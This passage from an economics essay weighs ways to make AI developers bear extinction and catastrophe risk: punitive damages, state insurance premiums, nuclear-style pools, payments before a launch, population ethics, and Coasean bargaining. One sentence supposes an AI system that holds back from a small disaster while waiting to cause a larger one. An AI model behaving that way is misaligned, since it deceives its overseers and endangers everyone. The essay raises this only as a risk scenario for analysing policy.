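Extinction is harder to cover. If it is valued at $8,200 trillion, as in the running example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected harm of $8.2 billion. If a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, the damages for it come to $82 billion, which a trillion-dollar firm can pay. At a 0.1% chance of extinction, the expected harm is $8.2 trillion, and the firm couldn't pay the damages even if a near miss were certain. The proposal therefore works for the one-in-a-million risks that Weil often uses as examples,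 but not for the risks that many developers say they are taking.

A firm might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer in the drug example could add a filter that blocks misleading messages to patients, which would be cheaper than making the system honest. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum summary of the proposal, Weil concedes this danger. The suggested remedy is to add large punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. The rule is sensible, but a court would need to know a lot about AI systems to apply it.

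American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. Weil would also apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, as the owner of a pet tiger does.

Weil gives a good reason for preferring lawsuits to a tax. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car, so a tax on carbon works better than suing drivers. Two AI models of the same size, by contrast, may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and when one of them hurts somebody, it is often possible to tell which. A court ruling after an accident also knows more than an official setting a tax beforehand. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil adds that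 juries don't have to estimate the risk accurately in each case, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because firms respond to what they expect to pay on average.

However, an overoptimistic developer won't expect to pay much, just as with a tax on actual harm. Weil would address this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company has to agree before they can deploy a system. But Weil believes policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American agencies use.

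### Paying the premium to the state

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's proposal would require a major change in the law, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the risk erratically, and that firms might gain more from hiring good lawyers than from making their systems safer. Trout would have the government act as the insurer instead. Developers would have to pay a fee, based on the estimated risk, for each training run of a model above a certain size.

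Our firm would pay a $20 billion premium before it did anything dangerous. It can afford this however rare near misses are, which is the main advantage over punitive damages. The scheme doesn't require the government to be able to pay out. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, and that the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. Insurance against extinction is insurance only in name, but the premium still gives the developer a reason to be careful.

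The fee's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Suppose they predict, on average, that 10% of the group will put the risk above 1%, but 25% do. That answer is more common than predicted, so the people who gave it earn a reward. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people expect, so an expert's honest opinion is their best guess at which answer will beat the group's prediction.

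Developers would still be tempted to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee but using it to calculate its rivals' fees. A developer would then have no reason to understate the risk unless the developers colluded to lower each other's fees.

These incentives reward honesty rather than accuracy, so if most experts share a mistake, they will be rewarded for reporting it honestly. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a record of past extinctions. Trout also recommends that the fee depend on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Trout criticises the fees the American government once charged nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, and so rewarded building a smaller plant but not running it more carefully. A fee based on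 computing would have the same fault unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

Trout would spend the money on safety research that the developers help choose. Under a formula called quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer has a budget of $4 million, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers has a budget of $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. The formula favours research that helps several firms, which each firm has too little reason to fund alone.

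### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for a regime of this kind. In the 1950s, American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record to work from. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required insurance, directed liability to the plant operators and capped it, and had the government cover some losses beyond the insurance. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

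*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends similar rules for AI. Developers alone would be liable for specified catastrophes, whether or not they were careless, and would have to carry insurance up to a cap.

The pool's record is encouraging. It employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and charges more for those they rate as riskier. According to Trout's 2025 study, a 1981 analysis of the premiums implied that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer. The utilities also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it once helped force out a company's chief executive by sharing warnings he had ignored.

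Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent disasters. Regulators also knew how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system will do what its makers intend. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a firm can pay, and that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making firms more careful.

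That reply is weaker for a very rich firm. With a cap of $200 billion, the trillion-dollar firm's expected liability falls from $1 billion to $200 million, so the cap removes most of the little incentive it had. Less development may also be the right result. In the running example, the firm shouldn't launch, because more care can't reduce the 2% risk of extinction.

### What insurers will cover

In 2025, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expected them to cover the losses AI had caused so far, such as copyright claims and invented answers from chatbots. But policies almost always excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and their limits were far too low to cover a catastrophe. By the end of the year, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

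Insurers became more wary in 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four ways for the United States to build a stronger market. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found the market split in September, with no clear standard and a risk of disputes over policies that don't mention AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies.

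Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A firm may be no less careful when its insurance excludes a harm, because people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage (moral hazard). A trillion-dollar firm with no cover for a $15 billion accident bears the whole loss, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. The exclusion does more harm when the firm can't afford to pay, because the victims then lose the money an insurer would have provided.

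Insurance makes firms safer overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh the moral hazard. Trout's 2025 study concludes that this is most likely for rare, large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Unlike customers, bystanders can't take their business elsewhere if a product keeps hurting them. The study recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbidding them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, a company owned by the firms it insures, because each member would have a reason to watch the others.

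Insurers probably wouldn't offer this cover voluntarily. Trout expects, from conversations with them, that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but that cover much beyond $500 million would be unavailable. The government would have to push the AI companies to form a mutual insurer or force the insurers into a pool.

Even then, a $2 billion policy would pay for one ten-thousandth of a $20 trillion disaster. At a 0.1% risk, that disaster adds $2 million to the insurer's expected costs and $20 billion to expected harm. Like the firm, the insurer has little reason to care whether a disaster does $2 billion of damage or $20 trillion, so the premium internalises almost none of the difference. The scheme could still help if the precautions that prevent a $2 billion disaster also make larger ones less likely. Trout expects that they would,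 though an AI system that waits until it can cause a larger disaster might never cause the smaller one.

Insurers have also done badly with dangers they hadn't thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies for free. Afterwards, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

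Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for developers could also leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, if it greatly increased their cost of insuring against injury and made them only a little safer. This objection is serious for everyday accidents but weaker for extinction, which nobody can insure against.

### Paying people before the launch

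The third claim, that no payment could reach the victims, is true only of payments made after the catastrophe. A firm could pay everyone it exposes to the risk beforehand. In the earlier calculation, a person with a $1 million value of a statistical life would accept a 0.1% risk of death for $1,010. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost about $8.3 trillion.

The firm could pay people after the launch, out of the $10 trillion it would earn if the launch went well. Money is no use to people after an extinction, so a promise of $1,010 if the launch goes well is worth as much to them as $1,010 beforehand, apart from the delay. In this respect, extinction is easier to compensate than a $20 trillion disaster, whose victims would need the money when the firm is bankrupt. Even so, the firm couldn't afford the payments at a 1% risk.

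In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), a paper about public projects such as roads, the philosopher John Broome questioned whether small payments for small risks should count as the price of a life. Suppose building a road will kill exactly one of a town's million people, and nobody knows which one. Each would accept the one-in-a-million risk for $1, so compensation totals $1 million. If the road is worth $5 million, it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.

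If an envelope in the town hall named the person who would die, and the mayor opened it, that person would probably refuse any amount of money and the road would fail the test. The road kills the same person whether or not the envelope is opened, so only the town's ignorance lets it pass. Broome thought that ignorance was a poor reason to put a low price on a death, because the officials already know that somebody in the town could not be compensated. He concluded that money was the wrong measure for the value of a life.

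Several economists replied in the same journal the following year. James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued that the relevant cost is the one people face when they decide. While the envelope is closed, everyone in the town prefers the road and the dollar, including the person who will die. Refusing the road for that person's sake would overrule everyone. People take the same kind of risk whenever they drive to a shop to save a few dollars.

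A person can consistently ask $1 for a tiny risk and refuse any sum for certain death, as the earlier ceiling on acceptable risk showed. But this doesn't settle which answer the officials should use. The reply to Broome is convincing if the town actually pays everyone and their risks are equal. It is much less convincing if the mayor could easily find out who will die and chooses not to. It also gives little support to the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which the person who dies may never have received the dollar.

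The argument works differently when everyone would die together. Compare two AI launches. The first is certain to kill 82 million people chosen at random, and the second has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. Each person faces a 1% risk of death either way, and would want about $11,100 to accept it. For the first launch, the envelope contains 82 million names, and Broome's objection applies in full because the deaths are certain and only the victims' identities are unknown. For the second, there is a 99% chance that the envelope is empty and a 1% chance that it contains everyone's name, so it is uncertain whether anyone will die at all.

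Broome's original objection therefore counts against the first launch but not the second, though many people would think the second worse. Someone could extend the objection by arguing that the cost is infinite if everyone's name is in the envelope, and that 1% of an infinite cost is still infinite. But the same reasoning would forbid a single car journey, which might also kill somebody.

How much people would ask for also depends on whether their children would die with them. The workers whose choices help set the value of a statistical life know that if they die, their children will probably live and may inherit the money. In an extinction the children would die too, so parents might reasonably want more than $1,010 to accept a 0.1% risk of it, but the firm could offer at most about $1,220.

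## Whether people not yet born can bear an external cost

A firm could pay everyone alive before a launch, but not the people who would be born later if humanity survived. In a lecture, Andrew Leigh counted their inability to bargain or sue among the reasons the world spends too little on preventing extinction. It is less obvious that they lose anything, because if humanity dies out they never exist, so nobody misses out on a life. All the charges calculated so far leave out future people.

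Economists have mostly encountered this problem in climate policy, because many of the people today's emissions will affect haven't been born yet. Broome (2018) argues in *Efficiency and Future Generations* that the ordinary theory of externalities still works when a policy changes who is born, but only with a much weaker idea of efficiency.

### Four lessons about externalities

Broome starts from four lessons that economics teaches when the population is fixed:

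1. With rare exceptions, an externality makes the economy inefficient, so a Pareto improvement is possible.
2. Some Pareto improvement removes the inefficiency completely, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to get rid of it.
3. If there is no other market failure, charging people for the external costs they cause removes the inefficiency, even if the victims receive none of the money.
4. The charge together with suitable transfers can lead to an efficient state that nobody likes less than the original one.

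The charge on the smoky factory illustrates the third lesson, and the payments that could make up its lost profit illustrate the fourth.

For climate change, the lessons imply that nobody in any generation has to make a sacrifice. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) uses two imaginary islands to explain how people alive in 2150 can pay people who died in 2080 to burn less coal. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog, and the wind is so strong that Leeward can send nothing back. Leeward can't pay for cleaner air, so no Pareto improvement is possible and the smog is an externality without any inefficiency. But if the people of Windward have also been floating gifts downwind, they can cut the smog a little and keep some of the gifts as payment, and both islands gain.

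The present generation resembles Windward because it leaves its successors roads, cities and unused natural resources along with a dirty atmosphere. It could build fewer roads and more windmills without consuming less, and its successors would probably prefer that mix.

Payments can also pass through people whose lives overlap. Suppose that cutting emissions would cost generation A 10 and benefit generation C, born after A has died, by 30. Generation B overlaps with both. When B is young, it gives A 15 through higher pensions. When B is old, it collects 20 from C, and the extra 5 makes up for the wait. A ends up 5 ahead, C 10 ahead, and B no worse off.

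Broome and Foley don't think this would be just. If someone harms you every day and you pay them to stop, you are both better off, but they still wronged you. Broome and Foley recommend the arrangement because decades of climate negotiations have shown that governments won't agree to a sacrifice.

A government could pay for AI safety in the same way. In the running example, it could borrow the $1 trillion needed for extra testing and leave later taxpayers to repay it. Those taxpayers would inherit a larger debt in return for a better chance of existing, but it is unclear whether a better chance of existing benefits anyone.

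### Why the population changes

Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A carbon tax changes where people work, how they travel and whom they meet, so it also changes which children they have. This is the non-identity effect. Within a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without the tax. Releasing a new AI model that changed millions of jobs would have the same effect, and so would delaying it.

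The non-identity effect undermines even the first lesson. With a fixed population, economists can point to a cleaner world in which the same people exist, some are better off and no one is worse off. But the steps needed to get there change who is born. Most people living in the dirty world of 2150 wouldn't exist in the clean one, so cleaning up can't make them better off.

Economists then have to decide whose preferences count when they compare two states, A and B. Broome sets out several possibilities:

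- A dominates B **from above** if at least one person who exists in A prefers A, and nobody who exists in A prefers B.
- A dominates B **from below** if at least one person who exists in B prefers A, and nobody who exists in B prefers B.
- A **narrowly** dominates B if at least one person who exists in both prefers A, and nobody who exists in both prefers B.

If two states contain entirely different people, and all of them prefer the state they live in, each state dominates the other from above.

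Narrow dominance can go round in a circle. In this example, the numbers show how well each person's life goes:

| State | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | Not born |
| Y | Not born | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | Not born | 1 |

Only Ben exists in both X and Y, and he prefers X. Only Cara exists in both Y and Z, and she prefers Y. Only Ann exists in both Z and X, and she prefers Z. So X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X.

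Dominance from below does a little better. People tend to adapt to their circumstances and favour the state they are in, so two states are unlikely to dominate each other, though Broome doesn't know how to show that adaptation also rules out circles. The first lesson still fails, because anyone in the dirty world who is glad to be alive and would never have been born in the clean one may prefer the dirty world, and one such person is enough to prevent the clean world from counting as an improvement.

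### Counting resources instead of preferences

Broome's solution is to treat present and future people differently. He still counts the preferences of present people, meaning everyone who exists whatever we do. For everyone else, he counts only the goods they consume. State A constrained dominates state B if at least one present person prefers A, no present person prefers B, and future people in A together consume goods at least as beneficial as those future people consume in B.

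The first lesson also holds under this definition, whatever the standard of what is beneficial, as long as the externality harms some present people, because present people can then make a deal among themselves and leave future people's goods alone. A more generous standard also allows swapping roads for windmills. The lessons about charging need one particular standard, that the new goods can be shared out among the future people of B so that none of them likes their share less.

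This solution protects the total amount of goods but not each person's share. Suppose 100 future people would have 1,000 units of goods, or 10 each. Present people prefer a policy that leaves 1,100 units but leads to 200 future people, who get 5.5 each. The policy passes, although every future person is much poorer than the 100 would have been without it. Broome accepts that this could be a severe objection. He also thinks it seriously weakens the claim that nobody has to make a sacrifice, because the claim now covers only present people.

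### A painless extinction

Broome doesn't discuss extinction, but his definitions apply to it. In the simplest case, one person is alive and another might be born later. If humanity survives, each has a welfare of 5. The living person could instead use a technology that raises their own welfare to 6, but humanity would then end painlessly and the second person would never be born.

| Test | Whose position counts | Is the ending an improvement on survival? |
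|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The living person, who is the only one in both outcomes | Yes |
| From above | The living person, who is the only one in the ending | Yes |
| From below | Both people | No, if the future person prefers existing |
| Constrained | The living person, plus the goods that future people consume | No, because future people would consume nothing |

So under two of these definitions, ending humanity is a Pareto improvement. This would still be true if it prevented the births of a trillion happy people instead of one, or if the living person gained only a hundredth of a point.

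These tests reject the ending only under particular assumptions. Dominance from below rejects it only if the future person prefers their life to never having existed. If they have no preference, the ending is an improvement by that test too. The constrained test rejects the ending because it counts what future people consume. A test of what the living leave behind might approve a painless extinction, which could leave every farm and city standing.

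Denying that extinction is an improvement doesn't amount to calling it bad. The living person prefers extinction, so survival isn't an improvement on it by any of the four tests. From below and under constrained dominance, the two outcomes are unranked. An economist who relied on those tests alone couldn't say that extinction was worse.

A transfer from the future person to the living person can change this. If the living person could take 1.1 units of welfare from the future person, perhaps by leaving a smaller inheritance, the outcome with survival would be (6.1, 3.9). The living person prefers that to the ending, and so does the future person if they are glad to exist. The future person also consumes something instead of nothing. Survival with the transfer is therefore better than the ending by all four tests, so the ending is inefficient in the ordinary economic sense.

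This works only if the living can take enough from what they would otherwise leave to later generations. If the most they could gain by leaving a smaller inheritance is 0.5, survival gives them 5.5 at best, and they would still prefer the ending. Broome and Foley acknowledge a similar limit for climate change, where the possible improvement depends on how much people can transfer backwards in time. The limit could be tighter for AI. If a risky model offered people alive today a cure for ageing, spending their grandchildren's inheritance would be a poor substitute for that cure.

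### Efficiency when people choose how many children to have

Economists who study birth rates already needed a definition of efficiency for a changing population, and Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt proposed two in 2007. *Property Rights and Efficiency in OLG Models with Endogenous Fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2012) applies them to whether people have too few children.

An outcome is A-efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone alive in both better off without making anyone alive in both worse off. This is nearly the same as the narrow test, so (5, 5) isn't A-efficient when (6, not born) is available.

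P-efficiency counts everyone who might exist, including people who are never born. To use it, an economist has to assume a welfare level for never being born. If that level is zero, the two outcomes become (5, 5) and (6, 0). Each outcome is better for one person, so neither dominates the other. If never being born were as good as a life at level 5, the second outcome would be (6, 5) and would dominate the first.

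A-efficiency doesn't always favour fewer people. In Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's opening example, people care only about their own consumption, and children keep everything they earn. Raising a child is costly and brings the parents nothing, so nobody has children. When these people are old, there are no workers and therefore nothing to eat. If they had a claim on part of their children's wages, they would have children and be better off. The missing market is one in which an unborn child could promise to repay the cost of its upbringing.

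In that example a missing market causes extinction, and A-efficiency is enough to classify the result as inefficient because the living need the people born after them. The same is true of any AI catastrophe that would kill people alive today or leave them without support in old age. A-efficiency can give the wrong answer only when the living do not need anyone born after them.

Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, finds serious faults in both definitions. The principle behind A-efficiency leads to circles like the one with Ann, Ben and Cara. It also ranks a world with one person above a world with any number of happy people, if the one person is slightly happier. The extinction example is a small version of the same result.

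A single person's preference decides each comparison in these circles, but Sakamoto shows that a circle also arises under a much stricter rule, which requires everyone except one person to prefer the change and the remaining person not to object. Imagine three people at different welfare levels. At each step everyone's welfare falls by a point, except that whoever reaches the bottom disappears at the next step and returns at the top one step later. Two of the three lose at every step, and the third can't compare the two states because they don't exist in one of them. Each state is therefore better than the next by the strict rule, but after six steps the first state returns.

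The principle behind P-efficiency can avoid circular rankings, but it requires someone to assign a value to never being born. If that value depends on each person's own preference, then replacing rich people who wish they had never been born with poor people who are glad to be alive counts as an improvement. Sakamoto also points out that nobody knows what people who don't exist yet would prefer.

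### A rescue that excludes extinction

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle*, try to keep the Pareto principle for existing people while comparing future people by Suppes–Sen dominance. This method ranks the future people under each policy by well-being and compares those at the same rank, regardless of who they are. A policy is an improvement if it is no worse for any existing person or at any rank among future people, and strictly better for at least one existing person or at one or more of those ranks.

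Suppose a climate policy leaves existing people's welfare unchanged and leads to two future people with welfare of 4 and 7. Without it, two different people would exist instead, with welfare of 3 and 6. The policy passes because the worse-off person has 4 instead of 3 and the better-off person has 7 instead of 6. It would fail Broome's constrained test, which requires at least one present person to gain.

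Broome had considered a comparison like this and rejected it, because cutting emissions might lead to the birth of someone so naturally miserable that clean air could not make up for it. If the two future people had 2 and 7, the policy would fail, although the pollution it prevents is harmful. The objection is correct in theory but probably matters little in practice, because nobody choosing a policy can foresee who will be miserable. Asheim and his co-authors assume that future identities are unobservable.

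The rescue depends on there being infinitely many future people whatever anyone does. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, give as a reason for this simplification that if the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, there could be about a million future people for every person alive now. Treating such a large number as infinite may do no harm for climate policy. For extinction, it leaves out the possibility being asked about, because every state they compare has infinitely many future people. In the two-person example, there is nobody in the ending to compare the future person with.

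The 2020 paper also proves that, under a strong form of impartiality and four other conditions, adding people to an infinite population never makes it better. This result doesn't support indifference to extinction, because an infinite population that loses one person is still infinite, whereas extinction leaves no one.

### Whether a missing life is a loss

These definitions of efficiency give different answers partly because people disagree about value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If never being born isn't bad for anyone, (6, not born) is better than (5, 5), because one person gains and nobody loses.

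The view fits the way people usually think about wrongdoing. Broome's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* discusses a surgeon who kills a visitor to the hospital and uses the organs to save five patients. More people survive, but the surgeon has wronged the visitor, who had a right not to be killed. When the harm lies in the distant future, anyone in the visitor's position is hard to find. A person living in 2150 might complain about our emissions, but if we had cut those emissions, that person would never have existed and would have had no right for us to respect. If humanity went extinct, no later person would exist to make such a complaint.

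According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, raising the average welfare of people in the far future doesn't increase the welfare of anyone in particular. Mogensen therefore doubts that we have a duty to prioritize this, even if the result would be better.

Many people also feel that adding a person to the world is neutral in itself, and policymakers usually act on this by ignoring how their decisions affect the number of births. Broome argues that this can't be right. If adding a person is exactly neutral, then (5, 3) and (5, 5), where the numbers are the two people's levels of wellbeing, are each as good as (5, not born), so they are as good as each other. But (5, 5) is plainly better, because the second person has a better life and the first is no worse off.

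A more careful version says that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. Suppose this holds for someone with a welfare of 1, so that (6, 1) is neither better nor worse than (6, not born). The outcome (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since it has more total welfare and shares it more equally. If (5, 5) were worse than (6, not born), then (6, 1) would be worse too, which contradicts the assumption. So survival at (5, 5) isn't worse than the ending at (6, not born), even though the living person loses a point and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of a person.

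Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out the living person's loss. Anyone who wants to say that the ending is better because it is better for the only person it affects would have to give up either the neutrality or one of the comparisons, and the comparisons are hard to deny.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Survival has a total of 10 and the ending has 6, so survival is better. The view gives people equal weight regardless of when they live. It ranks every pair of outcomes, and its rankings are never circular. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) argues for extending the view to risky choices, so that the best option has the highest expected total.

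Whether survival is better than the ending depends on how good a life has to be before adding it improves the world. Broome calls this the neutral level and subtracts it from each person's welfare before adding the results. If the neutral level is *u*, survival is worth 10 − 2*u* and the ending is worth 6 − *u*, so survival is better only if *u* is below 4. At a neutral level of 4.5, for example, survival is worth 1 and the ending 1.5.

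A low neutral level has its own unwelcome result. If it is zero, 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 have a total welfare of 50 billion, while 600 billion people with a welfare of 0.1 have 60 billion. The larger population counts as better, although none of its members has a life much better than nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers agree that it is repugnant. Raising the neutral level avoids it, but then adding a person with a decent life can make the world worse. Broome suspects there may be a range of neutral levels rather than a single one. If the range included both 3 and 5, neither survival nor the ending would be better.

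The choice between these views makes an enormous difference to the running example. Counting only people alive today, a model worth $100 trillion justified a chance of extinction of up to 1.2%. If each future life also counts for $1 million and the gain stays at $100 trillion, the limit falls quickly:

| Future people for each person alive today | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
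| 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.11% |
| 1 million | About 1 in 82 million |

The limit falls because the loss grows with the number of future people while the gain does not. If the model also made every future person about $12,200 richer, as it would the average person alive today, the limit would stay at 1.2% however many future people there were. But if the firm spent another ten years on safety first, people alive today could lose a lot while people born in 2200 would lose little, so counting future people mainly strengthens the case for waiting.

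None of this quite makes the unborn the victims of an externality. A person who never exists has no welfare for the firm to affect, unless one follows the P-efficiency approach and gives them a score of zero. Someone who accepts the total view can still think that the loss of all future generations is the worst thing about extinction, and that a firm should pay for risking it. But adding the value of missing lives to the charge relies on a judgement about what makes the world better, which goes beyond Pigou's theory.

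### The case that needs only the living

A great deal of prevention may be justified without settling any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more even if future generations don't matter at all. Jones's figures for AI safety spending, which also left out future generations, supported the same conclusion.

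Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures that the United States could take over ten years against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion and assume that they would make a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely. Because the world population is below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.

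Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

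The weakest number is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. The measures would have to cut the risk by at least 0.077 points for the benefits to living Americans to cover the full $400 billion, so there isn't much room for error. But they think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and their other assumptions are cautious. With a 0.5-point cut, a value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the total benefit would be more than 20 times the cost. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to people in other countries. We can learn little from it about AI in particular, since only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance and most of the rest to preventing pandemics.

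Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for political as well as moral reasons. Longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's distant future turns out, often argue that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Voters would never accept such sacrifices, but they would accept a policy that is good for them regardless of its effect on future generations.

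Shulman and Thornley also argue that the more extreme policy would add little safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. Governments would also adopt the cheapest measures first, so later spending would reduce the risk by less and less.

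This is convincing for dangers that could kill most people within the next few decades, because the same precautions protect the living and their descendants. It fails for risks that arise mainly after present people have died. Suppose an AI system is safe for 150 years and then has a 1% chance of causing extinction, perhaps because it has managed the economy so well that people have forgotten how to live without it. Nobody alive today would bear that risk, so a calculation that counts only their lives would give an external cost of zero. Broome's constrained dominance has the same gap, since his first lesson covers only externalities that harm at least some present people.

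Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count the people alive in 150 years, but discounting would greatly reduce the weight they get. In the running example, a 1% chance of extinction today has an expected cost of $82 trillion. If the same loss came in 150 years, its present value would be about $970 billion at a 3% discount rate and about $3.2 billion at 7%. A firm expecting to earn $10 trillion would pay either amount and launch. Broome accepts discounting for goods such as rice, because later people will probably be richer and benefit less from an extra bag. He argues against discounting people's lives merely because they come later, and without that discount the cost would still be $82 trillion.

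Shulman and Thornley recognise part of the gap. They discuss refuges that would save only a few of the people alive today but could allow survivors to rebuild civilisation, and call them pure longtermist goods. They propose that governments pay for such goods to the extent that citizens are willing to. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could raise that figure by persuading people to care more. But the figure measures how generous living people are, not how much is at stake for future generations. If living people became half as generous, the budget would fall by half, even though the danger to their descendants would be the same.

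## What costless bargaining would decide

Officials who set a charge or a safety budget have to guess what people would accept, but if people could bargain directly, they could decide for themselves. Suppose the firm could negotiate with all 8.2 billion people at once, everyone knew the risk and kept their promises, and the bargaining took no time or money. Coase used the same fiction to analyze disputes over noise and cattle, and under it the outcome of the running example is fairly definite.

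### A bargain over a 1% risk

Suppose first that the firm needs everyone's agreement. Each person would need about $10,000 to accept a 1% risk of extinction. The model's wider benefits are worth about $11,000 to the average person, so if everyone were average, they would all agree without any payment from the firm.

But the benefits will vary. Say half the world would gain $20,000 each and the other half $2,000, which still averages $11,000. Each person in the second half would need another $8,000 to agree. That comes to $33 trillion, and the firm has only $10 trillion, so the other $23 trillion has to come from the people who gain $20,000. They gain $10,000 more than they need to agree, so each would rather pay about $5,600 than lose the model. A deal is therefore possible, with about $18 trillion of net gain to share, but most of the compensation has to come from other members of the public.

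People would also demand different amounts. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and at that rate an American would want $100,000 to accept the risk. If the world average stays at $10,000, Americans, who are 4% of the population, would account for 40% of the total demand. Some people might refuse any sum, which would end the deal however easy it is to negotiate.

Suppose instead that the firm has the right to launch, and objectors must pay it not to. The people who gain only $2,000 would together pay up to $33 trillion. If only they were bargaining with the firm, they would pay it a little over $10 trillion to stop. But the other half of the world would lose $41 trillion if the launch were stopped, so it would outbid them. The launch goes ahead, as it did when everyone had a veto, except that the people who gain little now bear the risk and receive nothing for it.

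The $1 trillion of extra testing also happens either way. The public pays for it unless the firm needs permission, in which case the firm pays, because testing cuts what people demand for that permission by $41 trillion.

### When the right to launch decides the outcome

At a 1.5% risk, each person wants $15,000, and the same two halves of the world are no longer so evenly matched:

| Net gain from the launch | 1% risk | 1.5% risk |
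|---|---|---|
| People who gain $20,000 from the model | $41.0 trillion | $20.5 trillion |
| People who gain $2,000 from the model | −$32.8 trillion | −$53.3 trillion |
| The firm | $10.0 trillion | $10.0 trillion |
| Everyone together | $18.2 trillion | −$22.8 trillion |

If the firm needs permission, it can't get it, because the gainers can offer only $30.5 trillion to the losers, who want $53.3 trillion. If the firm has the right to launch, the losers must offer more than $30.5 trillion to stop it, or about $7,400 each. If they can raise only $5,000 each, their offer comes to $20.5 trillion and the firm launches. The outcome then depends on who holds the legal right, even though the risk, the benefits and the people are the same in both cases.

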